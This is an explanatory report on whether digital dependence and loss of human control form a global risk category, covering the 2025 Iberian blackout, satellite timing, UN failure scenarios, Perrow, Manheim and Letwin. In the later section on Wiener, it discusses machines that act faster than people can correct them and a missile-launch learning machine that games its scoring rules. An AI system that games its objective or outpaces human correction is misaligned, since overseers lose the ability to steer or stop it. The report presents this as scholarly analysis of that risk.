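# Digital dependence and loss of human control as a category of global risk

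## What the claim is, and the concepts it needs

Digital dependence is the condition in which people cannot maintain an essential service, such as electricity, payments or emergency calls, at an acceptable level without working digital systems. Researchers and governments disagree about whether it is a global risk in its own right, like pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, or a weakness that makes those risks worse. People who worry about dependence usually also worry that nobody understands the systems any more and that nobody can control them. Some of the disagreement arises because people often fail to distinguish between dependence, lack of understanding and lack of control.

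### One card payment

When a customer pays by card in a Spanish shop, the terminal sends a request through the shop's payment provider to the bank that issued the card. The bank confirms who the customer is, checks the balance and the risk of fraud, and approves or refuses the payment while the customer waits. This works only if the shop has electricity, the lines between the shop and the bank can carry data, and the computers at the payment provider and the bank are running.

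The chain also needs accurate time, which is easier to miss. GPS and other navigation satellites carry atomic clocks, and a receiver costing a few pounds can read the time from them to within billionths of a second. *Satellite-derived Time and Position*, a 2018 UK government review, describes which services rely on accurate time. Mobile networks need a frequency stable to 15 parts per billion, which British operators take either from satellites or from their own atomic clocks. Cash-machine networks need correct timestamps for fraud investigations, and in one case clocks that disagreed led to a wrongful arrest. Electricity grid operators need measurements timestamped to within a millionth of a second.

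Much of this chain stopped at once on 28 April 2025, when a power failure at 12:33 blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal for several hours. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compares that day's payments with those of 7 April, a similar Monday. Card transactions fell by about 55 per cent, and in small shops by more than 80 per cent at the worst moments. The tills, scales and invoicing computers used alongside card terminals had no power, and in many areas data connections came back only two hours after the electricity did. Flat batteries in the terminals explain little of the fall, since a terminal lasts about a day in ordinary use. Part of the fall had nothing to do with payment technology, because some shops closed and some customers put off buying.

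Large shops did much better. More of them had generators, and some could use a chip card feature that lets the terminal check the card and PIN offline and approve a payment up to a limit the bank has set in advance. A fallback is a way to deliver a service without the usual digital system, including the skills and equipment it needs. A shop with less of a fallback is more dependent on the digital system. Cash is the obvious fallback, but fewer than 4 per cent of Spanish cash machines had backup power.

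Some fallbacks are vulnerable to the same failure they are meant to cover. The *Payments Report 2026* from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, found that small businesses most often name cash and Swish, a phone payment service that also needs an internet connection, as what they would use if their regular internet connection failed. By then, the bank and the payments industry had agreed that shoppers should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card offline from 1 July 2026.

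### Dependence, understanding and control

Spanish shops' losses that afternoon came from dependence alone. It was clear why the cards had stopped working, and people could still fix the problem. The card processors' computers kept running on backup power, and early the next day, with electricity and networks back, people were withdrawing unusually large amounts of cash.

Loss of understanding means that no person or organisation can explain how a system works well enough to predict or repair it. Networks that rely on satellite timing come close to this. The 2018 reviewers concluded that often nobody understands how vulnerable these networks are, including the engineers who build and maintain them. An operator may wrongly believe she has an independent clock, because some internet time services also get their time from satellite receivers. Supposedly independent systems can then fail together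 because something they share has failed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Dependence and loss of understanding go together here, but they don't have to. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gives the example of a university, where people and departments affect one another in ways nobody can foresee. This does little harm, because a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

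Loss of control means that people can no longer steer, correct or stop a system without consequences they cannot bear. This can happen even if the system has not failed, because it can do just what its designers intended and still leave nobody able to change course. Perrow's dam is the opposite of the university. When part of the dam gives way, engineers can see exactly what is happening but may be unable to do anything about it. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in half an hour on 1 August 2012 to a runaway algorithm. No essential service depended on the algorithm, so this was loss of control without dependence.

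Whether anyone controls a system is a separate question from who controls it. According to the UK Government's *Positioning, Navigation and Timing*, Britain gets almost all of its positioning and timing from satellites, chiefly GPS. British ministers cannot control GPS, but American operators can, so nobody has lost control of it in the sense above. Similarly, Finance Finland notes in *Even a prolonged service disruption will not stop in-store payments* that a fault at one unprepared company can halt the whole card payment chain, and that parts of the chain may be abroad, beyond the reach of national law.

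The remedies also differ. A generator can keep a shop's tills running during a power cut, but it does not help the shopkeeper understand the payment network. Even a perfect map of that network would not supply the power the tills need.

E. M. Forster's 1909 short story *The Machine Stops* depicts all three losses. People live in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, light, food and conversation. The authorities remove the fallback by abolishing the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects. Each technician has mastered a portion of the Machine, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Faults appear in the music and the bath water, and people get used to them. Then the beds stop appearing, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. One day communication fails all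 over the world, and people die in the tunnels by the hundred. The story is fiction, not evidence, but it shows how one loss might lead to another: people who never have to manage without a system forget how it works, and then cannot correct it. The one character who has explored the surface says he met people living there, so even this collapse does not cause extinction.

### How bad, and by what route

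Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. They suggest a rough threshold of the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, would fall below this threshold. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid that term because deciding which losses are as bad as extinction requires a value judgement, and write about extinction risk and collapse risk instead.

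A systemic risk arises from the connections between parts of a system, and its harm can spread through the whole. In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) find problems with two tighter definitions. The OECD defined a systemic risk as one that affects the systems on which society depends, but did not indicate how large the effect must be. A popular definition from finance, the breakdown of an entire system rather than its parts, also covers the lighting of a match. Renn and colleagues prefer to start from agreed examples, such as the financial crisis of 2008, where they find risks that are global, highly interconnected, non-linear (a small cause can have a large effect) and partly a matter of chance.

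Under the broad definition, a systemic risk can be of any size. Losing satellite timing would be systemic by almost anyone's standard, since it could affect phones, power and finance together. The UK Government cites an estimated cost of £1.42 billion for one day without navigation satellites and £7.64 billion for a week. Financial losses are a poor guide to deaths, but these figures do not suggest that anything near a tenth of humanity would die.

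Risk analysts also split a risk into the hazard (the harmful event), the exposure (the people and things it could affect) and the vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). For example, the power cut on 28 April was a hazard to which a corner shop and a supermarket on the same Madrid street would both have been exposed. If the corner shop had no generator and no way to take payments offline, it would have been more vulnerable than a supermarket that had both, and would have had to close while the supermarket stayed open.

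Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that early work on global catastrophe often treated the hazard as the whole risk and neglected how the world would respond. Much of the debate over digital dependence is about which component of risk it is. A faulty software update is a hazard, while having no way to work without the software is a vulnerability, which exists even when nothing goes wrong.

### Why some accidents are normal

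A separate issue is whether complicated systems are bound to fail badly now and then, however careful people are. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led Perrow to this question. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. More than half of the reactor core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not noticed what the others had missed.

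In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow drew on this case and others to build a theory with two variables, the complexity of interactions and the tightness of coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Interactions on an assembly line are simple, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Coupling is tight when the process cannot wait, there is only one way to do the job, and substitutes are few, which leaves so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.

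Complexity means that small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Tight coupling then lets them grow into a cascade before anyone understands what is happening. In a cascade, one system's failure causes failures in others that depend on it. Perrow calls accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. Adding safeguards does not reliably prevent them, because each safeguard adds complexity of its own. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

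The card payment fits this scheme fairly well. Online approval is tightly coupled because the sale can't go through without the bank's answer, while the offline chip restores some slack. Slack is therefore partly a matter of choice. Perrow's own example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once the technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents competes with High Reliability Theory, which stresses training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. Perrow, who is not a neutral witness, reports that Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate. Perrow also concedes that Challenger, Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez were avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes, and that such accidents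 are far more frequent than "normal" ones. His theory doesn't give a rate, so an accident that must happen eventually could be ten years away or a thousand.

Bhopal also persuaded Perrow that catastrophes are hard to bring about. The gas leak there killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases with the same potential at American plants over 20 years, but the other conditions present at Bhopal, such as the wind, a crowd of people nearby and the lack of any warning, did not coincide in any of them. Applied to digital systems, his work gives good reason to expect large and baffling failures, but much weaker reason to expect catastrophic ones.

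### What a risk category is for

How a government categorises a risk determines who is responsible for it. In Britain the Cabinet Office gives each type of emergency a lead department, which has to assess the risk, reduce it, plan for it, and run the response and the recovery. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists 46 types. A card payment depends on services that fall under several of them. The Treasury leads on financial services, the energy department on electricity, and the science and technology department on telecommunications and most satellite failures. No department is responsible for the whole system behind the payment until the Cabinet Office steps in. The UK Government has since made the Cabinet Office joint lead for what it calls whole-system risks.

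In July 2026 British officials gave "digital resilience failure" its own entry in the national register of risks, drawing on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). The government classifies artificial intelligence, by contrast, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden event. The minister Dan Jarvis gave that answer in February 2026, when a member of Parliament asked whether the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* defines chronic risks as causing harms of their own and also being able to make sudden emergencies more likely and more serious. At least one official scheme therefore allows for a risk that also makes other risks worse.

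A category does not bring money by itself. An older government factsheet on the *National Security Risk Assessment* cautioned that higher priority "does not automatically mean greater resources", since some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough. But a category can lead to someone being made responsible for the risk. The 2018 reviewers asked the government to list the loss of satellite timing and positioning as a separate risk, rather than only as a side effect of space weather. By 2025 the register included the technical failure of a satellite constellation, and a new national office was responsible for the whole subject. The order of events does not prove that the entry produced the office, but people who want a new category hope for roughly this result. Renn and colleagues add that concepts are not true or false in the way statements are, but can make some actions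 look legitimate and others not. Whether digital dependence is a risk category therefore depends partly on what would follow from treating it as one.

There are four main positions on digital dependence as a global risk. *When digital systems fail*, by the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) and its partners, represents the view that dependence is a global risk of its own, because an unintended failure could spread faster and further than existing arrangements can handle. Others see the danger in the loss of human control, which could grow even while every system works as it should. Many people who classify global risks treat dependence as a weakness that makes wars, pandemics and solar storms worse, and see no need for a separate category. Sceptics accept that digital failures can be serious and expensive, but expect people to repair, improvise and recover long before the harm becomes a global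 catastrophe.

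## The view that digital dependence is a global risk of its own

The fullest case for this view is *When digital systems fail*, which UNDRR published in May 2026 with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and Sciences Po, a university in Paris. The academic Jan Verlin led the writing, with help from a panel of 12 experts from bodies such as the World Food Programme, the European Space Agency and the British telecoms regulator. The report is for the general public and did not go through formal peer review, so its authority comes mostly from the panel's experience and the studies it cites.

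### What counts as a critical digital risk

UNDRR and its partners define critical digital risks as "large-scale catastrophic threats to digital infrastructure" that could set off cascading failures across connected systems and do more harm than the direct physical damage. They don't specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. A flood that wrecks a data centre might qualify if hospitals, banks and ports in several countries depended on it, but not if the only loss were the building and its machines. The partners call a large, escalating failure of this kind a "digital pandemic".

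The definition covers only accidental digital disruption. When a journalist at the launch asked about deliberate damage to systems, Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, replied that this was outside the report's scope, according to UN Geneva's *Press briefing*.

UNDRR and its partners divide the infrastructure into four layers:

- Power grids come first, because everything else needs electricity.
- Submarine cables carry more than 99 per cent of international internet traffic, and the world has only a few hundred of them.
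- Satellites provide time, position and some communications.
- Data centres store the records and run the software that hospitals, banks and governments use. The world had more than 11,800 of them by early 2024, about 40 per cent of them in the United States.

Companies often build data centres in clusters, so one flood or heatwave can hit several at once. When operators move the work elsewhere, they can overload the sites still running.

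Kishore gave an example of how a failure passes between layers. He said most phone masts have about nine hours of backup power. If a power cut lasts longer, the phone network fails, and so do the cash machines that need it. Small markets in remote places then stop trading because nobody has cash.

The partners complain that existing plans mostly assume one short-lived problem at a time, with a well-rehearsed solution. Digital failures can break that assumption in two ways. One event, such as a solar storm, can hit several layers at once. Or a first event can use up the spare capacity, so that a second event, which people could easily have handled on another day, causes serious damage. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) similarly concludes that most British plans address a single crisis, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several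 that coincide or set one another off.

### A solar storm, hour by hour

In September 1859 a solar storm now known as the Carrington event gave telegraph operators in Europe and North America electric shocks, and sparks from the equipment set some offices on fire. No storm as strong has hit Earth since people began to use digital systems, though one of similar strength narrowly missed in 2012. Estimates of the chance that one will hit in the next ten years range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent, depending on the statistical model.

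UNDRR and its partners describe what might happen if such a storm struck today. They drew on past events, scientific literature and expert knowledge, but the timings below are illustrations rather than predictions.

The scenario begins about 18 hours before impact, when monitors detect a coronal mass ejection, a huge cloud of charged particles from the Sun, heading for Earth. Three power companies in northern latitudes reduce the load on their transformers, the machines that change the voltage between parts of a grid. Airlines start grounding polar flights, and a large cloud computing company suspends its operations at high latitudes. Most organisations do nothing. The people who receive the warning have never been through such a storm, and nobody has tested their systems against one.

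Two hours after impact, satellite navigation signals have become unreliable across the world. Air traffic falls to a fraction of normal, emergency services lose their routing, and driverless cars and precision farm machinery stop. Payments also fail, because clearing systems, which work out what banks owe one another, use satellite time to establish which transaction came first. When the timestamps become unreliable, the systems reject the transactions.

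Between hours four and eight, the storm drives electric currents through power grids, and some transformers fail. The failures spread with the storm front and use up repair capacity before any grid has fully recovered. By hour eight, several grids have lost central control, and data centres are starting to run out of backup power.

From hour 12 to hour 72, people try to do the work by hand. Hospital staff who have only used electronic records cannot find patient information. Bank branches without cash reserves cannot serve customers, and traffic management fails in the most digitised cities. The outage continues beyond three days because replacement transformers take 12 to 18 months to arrive and there is no strategic reserve of them.

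The length of the disaster depends almost entirely on those transformers. A storm can bring down a grid without ruining it. In 1989 one left six million people in Quebec without power for nine hours. The disaster would last for months only if the storm destroyed many transformers at once, and the partners do not estimate how many it would destroy or how many people would die. The only measure of overall harm they cite is a 2013 assessment by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, which put the cost to North America alone at 0.6 to 2.6 trillion dollars.

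### A heatwave and a broken cable

The heatwave scenario is smaller, but it better illustrates how a crisis could begin unnoticed. For the first two days, data centres in one region struggle to stay cool, and electricity use reaches 97 per cent of the grid's capacity. The grid operator follows a standard procedure and cuts power to some districts for 8 to 12 minutes at a time. Each problem is too small to trigger an alarm in the organisation that has it, so nobody declares an emergency.

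On day three, low rivers delay deliveries of generator fuel, and several thousand phone masts lose their cooling. The backup power at one data centre fails during a 14-minute cut. The centre takes 31 hours to recover, and in that time the health authority cannot see which hospitals have free beds or use the system that routes ambulances. Emergency response times in the area rise by 34 per cent. Nobody had consulted the health authority when the routing system moved to the cloud 18 months earlier. On day six, officials try to send a new public warning, but the main alert platform is also down. They use radio instead, and many people never get the warning.

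UNDRR and its partners based the third scenario on Tonga, where a volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke the only international cable and cut the country off for five weeks. In the scenario, the eruption breaks cables at a hub where many meet. Satellites can carry about 8 per cent of normal traffic, and governments compete for that capacity because they have never agreed who should get it first. The nearest available repair ship is nine days away and needs permission to cross three countries' waters. Banks stop clearing payments after 48 hours, ports slow by 60 per cent, and a rural doctor cannot find out what medicines a patient is taking. On day eight, the remaining cables also fail because of undetected damage from the eruption. The region relies on radio and paper until day 21.

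The repair is harder because private companies from several countries own the cables. Governments, regulators and satellite operators each have a part in the response, but nobody has both the authority and the ships to carry out the repair.

Each step in these stories is plausible, and many have precedents, but this doesn't show that the whole sequence is likely, because every step has to happen. A hospital that printed its bed list each morning, or a data centre with an extra tank of fuel, could interrupt it. A defender of the report can reply that there are many possible sequences and only one has to occur. The partners do not provide probabilities for the steps, so neither side can settle the question.

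### What UNDRR and its partners want done

The report's recommendations fall under six priorities, which UNDRR also sets out in its own summary:

1. Build knowledge by identifying the critical risks, mapping which sectors depend on which, and modelling how failures spread.
2. Update risk management so that governments treat accidental disruption as a core risk, with clear legal definitions and incentives to prepare.
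3. Strengthen international standards, including standards for analogue fallbacks, and plan for scenarios jointly across energy, finance, telecommunications and emergency services.
4. Coordinate in advance on space weather, submarine cables, satellites and data centres.
5. Strengthen society's resilience, partly by keeping up the skills that people need to work without digital systems.
6. Build trust among governments, communities and private operators, so that they share information and act on early warnings.

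Most of these priorities would be worth pursuing even if digital dependence were only a weakness that made other disasters worse. A grid operator, for example, needs spare transformers however officials classify the risk. Only the second priority requires a separate category of risk, because it would have governments recognise accidental disruption as a risk that somebody must manage.

ITU has continued to raise the issue. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it was on the agenda at ITU's main conference in late November 2026, where 179 member states reached agreements that covered resilience, among other things. On 30 November, at the first Global Digital Resilience Forum in Dubai, ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, warned that the next crisis was "a matter of when, not if" (Euronews, *Outages and digital pandemics*, 2026). Kishore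 had used almost the same words in May. The claim is unlikely to be wrong, but it is not very informative because it does not specify how large the crisis would be.

### Why two backups can fail together

The mobile alert system in the heatwave scenario was supposed to work independently of data networks, but both used the same phone masts. When the masts overheated, both systems failed, which is known as a common-cause failure.

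Suppose an ambulance service has two backup radio links, and each fails 1 time in 100 when crews need it. If the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose both need a time signal from the same satellites, and both fail whenever it is missing, which happens 1 time in 1,000. The rest of the time, they still fail together 1 time in 10,000. The chance that both fail is now 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 11 in 10,000, which is 11 times as high as without the shared signal.

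Testing the links one at a time would hardly reveal this, because each on its own now fails 1.1 times in 100 instead of once. Buying more links of the same kind would not help much either:

| Number of backup links | Chance that all fail if they share nothing | Chance that all fail if they share the time signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 in 10,000 | 110 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
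| 3 | 0.01 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

Buying more links cannot bring the figure below 10 in 10,000, the rate at which the signal itself fails. Giving just one of two links its own clock would bring the figure back to about 1 in 10,000. These numbers are made up, but the same pattern holds generally.

### Fragility without a dangerous invention

The UN report describes failures that could happen now. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, makes a more ambitious claim about where technology leads in the long run, building on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are good for humanity, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation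 extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at governing itself.

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that the accumulation of useful technologies that build on one another could endanger humanity, even if it never draws a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He proposes that if development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

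The simplest version of the argument is that a system that needs all of its parts becomes more likely to fail as parts are added. If it has N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). With 100 parts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, that chance is about 9.5 per cent. Real systems have spare parts and workarounds, so this calculation is a starting point and not an estimate.

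Manheim's main example is a farm. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and draught animals. It could fail, but neighbouring farms seldom failed for the same reason at the same time, so a farmer could borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock or what to order, and neighbouring farms may have the same problem on the same day.

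Fragility will keep growing only if three conditions hold, and Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency. Society must not become so rich that spare capacity costs almost nothing. Weak points must also stay hard to find, because engineers who could foresee every failure could add a safeguard for each.

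Growing fragility does not by itself bring about collapse. That takes three further conditions:

- People cannot return to simpler systems. Farmers have thrown out the old equipment, and the workers who knew the old methods have left.
- Failures are rare enough that people go on building until their systems are far too complex to maintain or replace.
- Failures spread from system to system, or strike many systems together because all of them rely on the same thing.

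An example of the last condition came after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut. They had tried to protect themselves against supply problems but had not checked their suppliers' own suppliers.

Manheim argues that companies acting in their own interest will spend less on fixing such weaknesses than society would want, because a company can lose no more than its own value, while its failure may also hurt many others. Moderate spending on resilience may even make matters worse, because less frequent failures let complexity grow for longer, which makes the eventual failure larger.

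Ecosystems seem to be a counterexample, since they are complex and often very resilient. Manheim replies that several different species can usually fill the same role in an ecosystem, whereas engineers tend to back up a machine with a nearly identical one. Computer networks are a harder case for him, and he concedes that they are not fragile, because engineers designed them to survive faults. But he points out that the engineers designed for the faults they expected.

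The hypothesis is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical, and his hypothesis, like Perrow's theory, gives no rate or date. It also requires failures to be rare, which fits poorly with the UN report's list of broken cables and flooded or overheated data centres from many of the past 20 years. Every such outage is evidence that digital failures spread. Frequent small failures are also mildly reassuring, because each is a chance to find a weak point before anyone builds more on top of it.

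Manheim's remedies differ from Bostrom's. Better policing might stop someone from using a dangerous invention, but it would not reduce fragility, which can cause harm without anyone intending it. He would instead direct more research money to technologies that make systems resilient, and have researchers consider how each new technology might fail and what else would fail with it.

### Letwin's case for simple backups

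Oliver Letwin, a Cabinet Office minister from 2010 to 2016, came to the subject through his responsibility for Britain's national resilience. His book *Apocalypse How?* (2020) alternates chapters of fiction and analysis. In the story, a solar storm knocks out the electricity grid and some satellites at midnight on 31 December 2037, in a Britain that no longer uses cash or petrol cars. One character cannot drive onto the motorway because his car needs a satellite feed to register. According to the plot summary in Newcastle University's *Disaster Management in a Crisis*, the power is off for five days and many thousands of people die, often elderly or vulnerable. Councils cannot find the people in their care because the addresses are on computers.

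Letwin compares this with the 1970s. The telephone service had its own power supply. Telegrams and telex, a system for sending typed messages between offices, ran on separate networks. People paid by cash or cheque, and many power stations could start up without electricity from the grid, known as "black-start capability". If one network failed, the others would probably keep working. Since then, *Apocalypse How?* argues, electricity, the internet, mobile phones and satellite positioning have almost become a single "network of networks" on which nearly everything else relies.

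Letwin recommends deliberately old-fashioned backups: walkie-talkies, analogue phone lines, and records of critical infrastructure that people can read without a computer. In an interview with Byrne (*Oliver Letwin's Apocalypse*), he complained that governments put great effort into preventing network failures and very little into coping with them. He made the same point to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in June 2021 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He argued that because nobody can prevent or even foresee every emergency, the most valuable preparations are those that do not depend on predicting what will go wrong.

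The ambulance example shows why a crude backup can be a good one. Suppose the service replaces one of its two radio links with walkie-talkies that fail 1 time in 20, five times as often as the link they replace. But they run on ordinary batteries and need no time signal. The chance that both backups fail falls from 11 in 10,000 to about 5.5 in 10,000, because the walkie-talkies share nothing with the remaining link that could make both fail together. This works only if the crews have charged batteries and know how to use the sets, and if walkie-talkies can do enough of the job. They could not replace a hospital's patient records or a bank's clearing system.

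Letwin has changed his mind about who should be in charge of national resilience. According to *Why we are fatally unprepared when crises strike* (Williams, 2020), his book proposed appointing one person, with a small team of experts to set up the fallbacks. By 2021 he had decided that neither a minister nor a ministry would ever get the money. He told the peers that Britain needed an independent body, set up by statute like the committee that advises on climate change, to report publicly on the gaps. He also imagined a UN convention to protect global networks.

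Williams thought the book failed to consider whether the governments in which Letwin served had put critical networks at greater risk. That criticism of Letwin is fair, but it does not weaken the argument for walkie-talkies. A more serious limitation for this report is that the book covers only Britain, whose neighbours could presumably still send help. Letwin told Byrne that he found a failure of the whole world's systems "perfectly imaginable", but left it out so that readers would not dismiss the story as an extreme case.

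### What would make it a separate category

Supporters of a separate category can point to three features that set digital failure apart from the hazards that cause it.

The first is a shared dependency. Solar storms, heatwaves and undersea eruptions are very different hazards, studied by different specialists, but each could stop payments, emergency calls and access to hospital records, because these services all use the same grids, cables, satellites and data centres. UNDRR and its partners also list droughts, hurricanes and runaway collisions between pieces of space debris as possible causes. This is the best argument for treating digital dependence as its own category, since officials who prepare for each hazard separately may never examine the services that all of them could disrupt.

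The second feature is that the failure, unlike a flood, is invisible when it begins. When a distant data centre overheats, a shopkeeper sees only a card terminal that has stopped working, and may assume that the fault is in the shop. People lose time looking for the wrong cause while the failure spreads. This describes the heatwave scenario well but the solar storm less well, since forecasters would have most of a day's warning and the blackouts would be obvious. Pandemics can also spread before anyone notices them, so the feature is not unique to digital failure.

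The third feature, the loss of the tools needed for recovery, is more distinctive. *Apocalypse How?* contrasts modern societies with a medieval manor, which grew its own food and hardly needed the outside world, but was almost helpless against famine or plague because it could not call for help. Modern societies survive disasters that would have overwhelmed the manor because they can move people and supplies quickly to where they are most needed. They do this with phones, transport and electricity, which a large digital failure would take away. Engineers would have to repair the grid while short of the communications they normally use to coordinate. Kishore added at the launch that the analogue equipment and expertise people expect to fall back on are disappearing.

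These features explain why a digital failure might spread widely and last a long time, but not why it would kill on the scale of a global catastrophe. UNDRR and its partners do not claim that a tenth of humanity would die. Their scenarios include slower ambulances and missing medical records, but no death tolls. When Kishore spoke of tens or hundreds of millions of people at the UN Geneva briefing, he meant people whom a failure could affect. Thousands die in Letwin's fictional scenario, and Manheim, who does write about collapse, says it depends on a long series of assumptions. For a digital failure to kill 800 million people, supplies of food, clean water or medicine would have to fail for a long time in many countries at once, and UNDRR, Letwin and Manheim do not explain in any detail how that would happen.

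## The view that the danger is loss of human control, even when the systems work

Other writers worry that people could lose the power to change what systems do while the systems keep running, whereas UNDRR, Letwin and Manheim worry about systems that stop. Nothing has to break for people to lose control, so a record of outages is not evidence for or against this danger. The earliest writers on loss of control worried that machines could become too fast for people to supervise. Later ones worried that societies could become unable to function without their machines, and the most recent worry that machines could operate without people.

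### Machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given enough time. But he argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and by then their criticism is useless. He therefore rejected the view, held by many people at the time, that makers can always step in because a machine can do only what they put into it.

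His evidence came from checkers programs that recorded past games and used them to adjust how much weight to give factors such as the number of pieces on the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer had chosen the factors, but not the resulting strategy.

A checkers program cannot do much harm, so Wiener was more concerned about the same methods in industry and war. He imagined an owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Every machine works, and he could have switched them off at any time in those six months.

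Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia rather than paralysis. A person with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but falls over because she cannot feel the position of her limbs. The factory owner likewise has the power to act but lacks the information he needs, so an off switch gives people control only if they can tell in time when to press it.

People also need to have given the machine the right purpose. Wiener thought armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles, and would have to train them on war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, a machine could choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

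Wiener's bottle factory is a weaker example than it looks, because the mistake went on for six months, and an owner who counted his stock every week would have caught it within a week or two. Knight Capital's half-hour loss fits the argument better, although its algorithm was faulty and Wiener was writing about machines that work correctly. His point holds where the machine acts faster than anyone can check and nobody can undo the result. In other cases, a routine check such as a weekly stock count may be enough.

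Wiener also anticipated a slower way to lose control. He observed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master instead of obeying him. The master still owned the slave, but he relied on the slave's judgement.

### Systems that people serve but cannot steer

Wiener mostly imagined one owner and one machine, but the political theorist Langdon Winner applied the problem to whole societies. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) observed that technology kept surprising people and that they kept failing to understand it. He did not think more data would solve this, because people also lacked "bearings," a way to judge what the data meant for their choices.

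In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner preferred to ask what governs, whereas political scientists usually ask who governs. He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that its leaders must meet, whoever they are. A new energy minister, for example, may have strong opinions about the power grid, but she still has to keep supply equal to demand every second.

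Winner used the term "technological drift" for the way people gradually commit themselves to networks of technology without realising how hard it will be to get out, as The Society Pages explains. Each technology also needs others to support it. A hospital that adopts electronic records needs servers, technicians, reliable electricity and staff training, and each of those has its own requirements. The hospital may never have made a decision about this whole arrangement, only about the records.

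People's aims can change too. Mars Hill Audio describes what Winner called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Suppose a school buys software to mark multiple-choice tests so that teachers have more time to teach essay writing. A few years later, the school judges its teachers by test scores, and hardly anyone teaches essays. The software works perfectly and the head could cancel it at any time, but the school no longer aims to make more time for essay writing.

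Reverse adaptation is difficult to tell from an ordinary change of mind. The teachers may have decided that short tests are fairer. To find out, people could try what Winner suggests in his last chapter, which is to agree to disconnect selected technologies for a while and study what happens. He called this Luddism as epistemology, after the English textile workers who broke machines. If the school gave up the software for a term and the teachers went back happily to essays, the software had probably been shaping their aims. If the school could not get through the term without it, that would show how dependent the school had become.

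The American earth scientist Peter Haff went further and described large-scale technology as a system with dynamics of its own. He called it the technosphere, and it includes the people and institutions that keep the machines going as well as the machines. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, summarised its behaviour in six rules:

- **Inaccessibility:** large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of the people in it.
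- **Impotence:** most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
- **Control:** a person cannot control a system that can behave in more ways than she can.
- **Reciprocity:** people can interact directly only with systems of about their own size.
- **Performance:** most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running.
- **Provision:** the technosphere must provide conditions in which most people can survive and work.

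All six apply to an accountant at an electricity company. The grid does not act on her directly, since her instructions come from a manager, and she cannot change how it works on her own. She helps keep it running by sending out bills, and in return she gets wages, light and heat.

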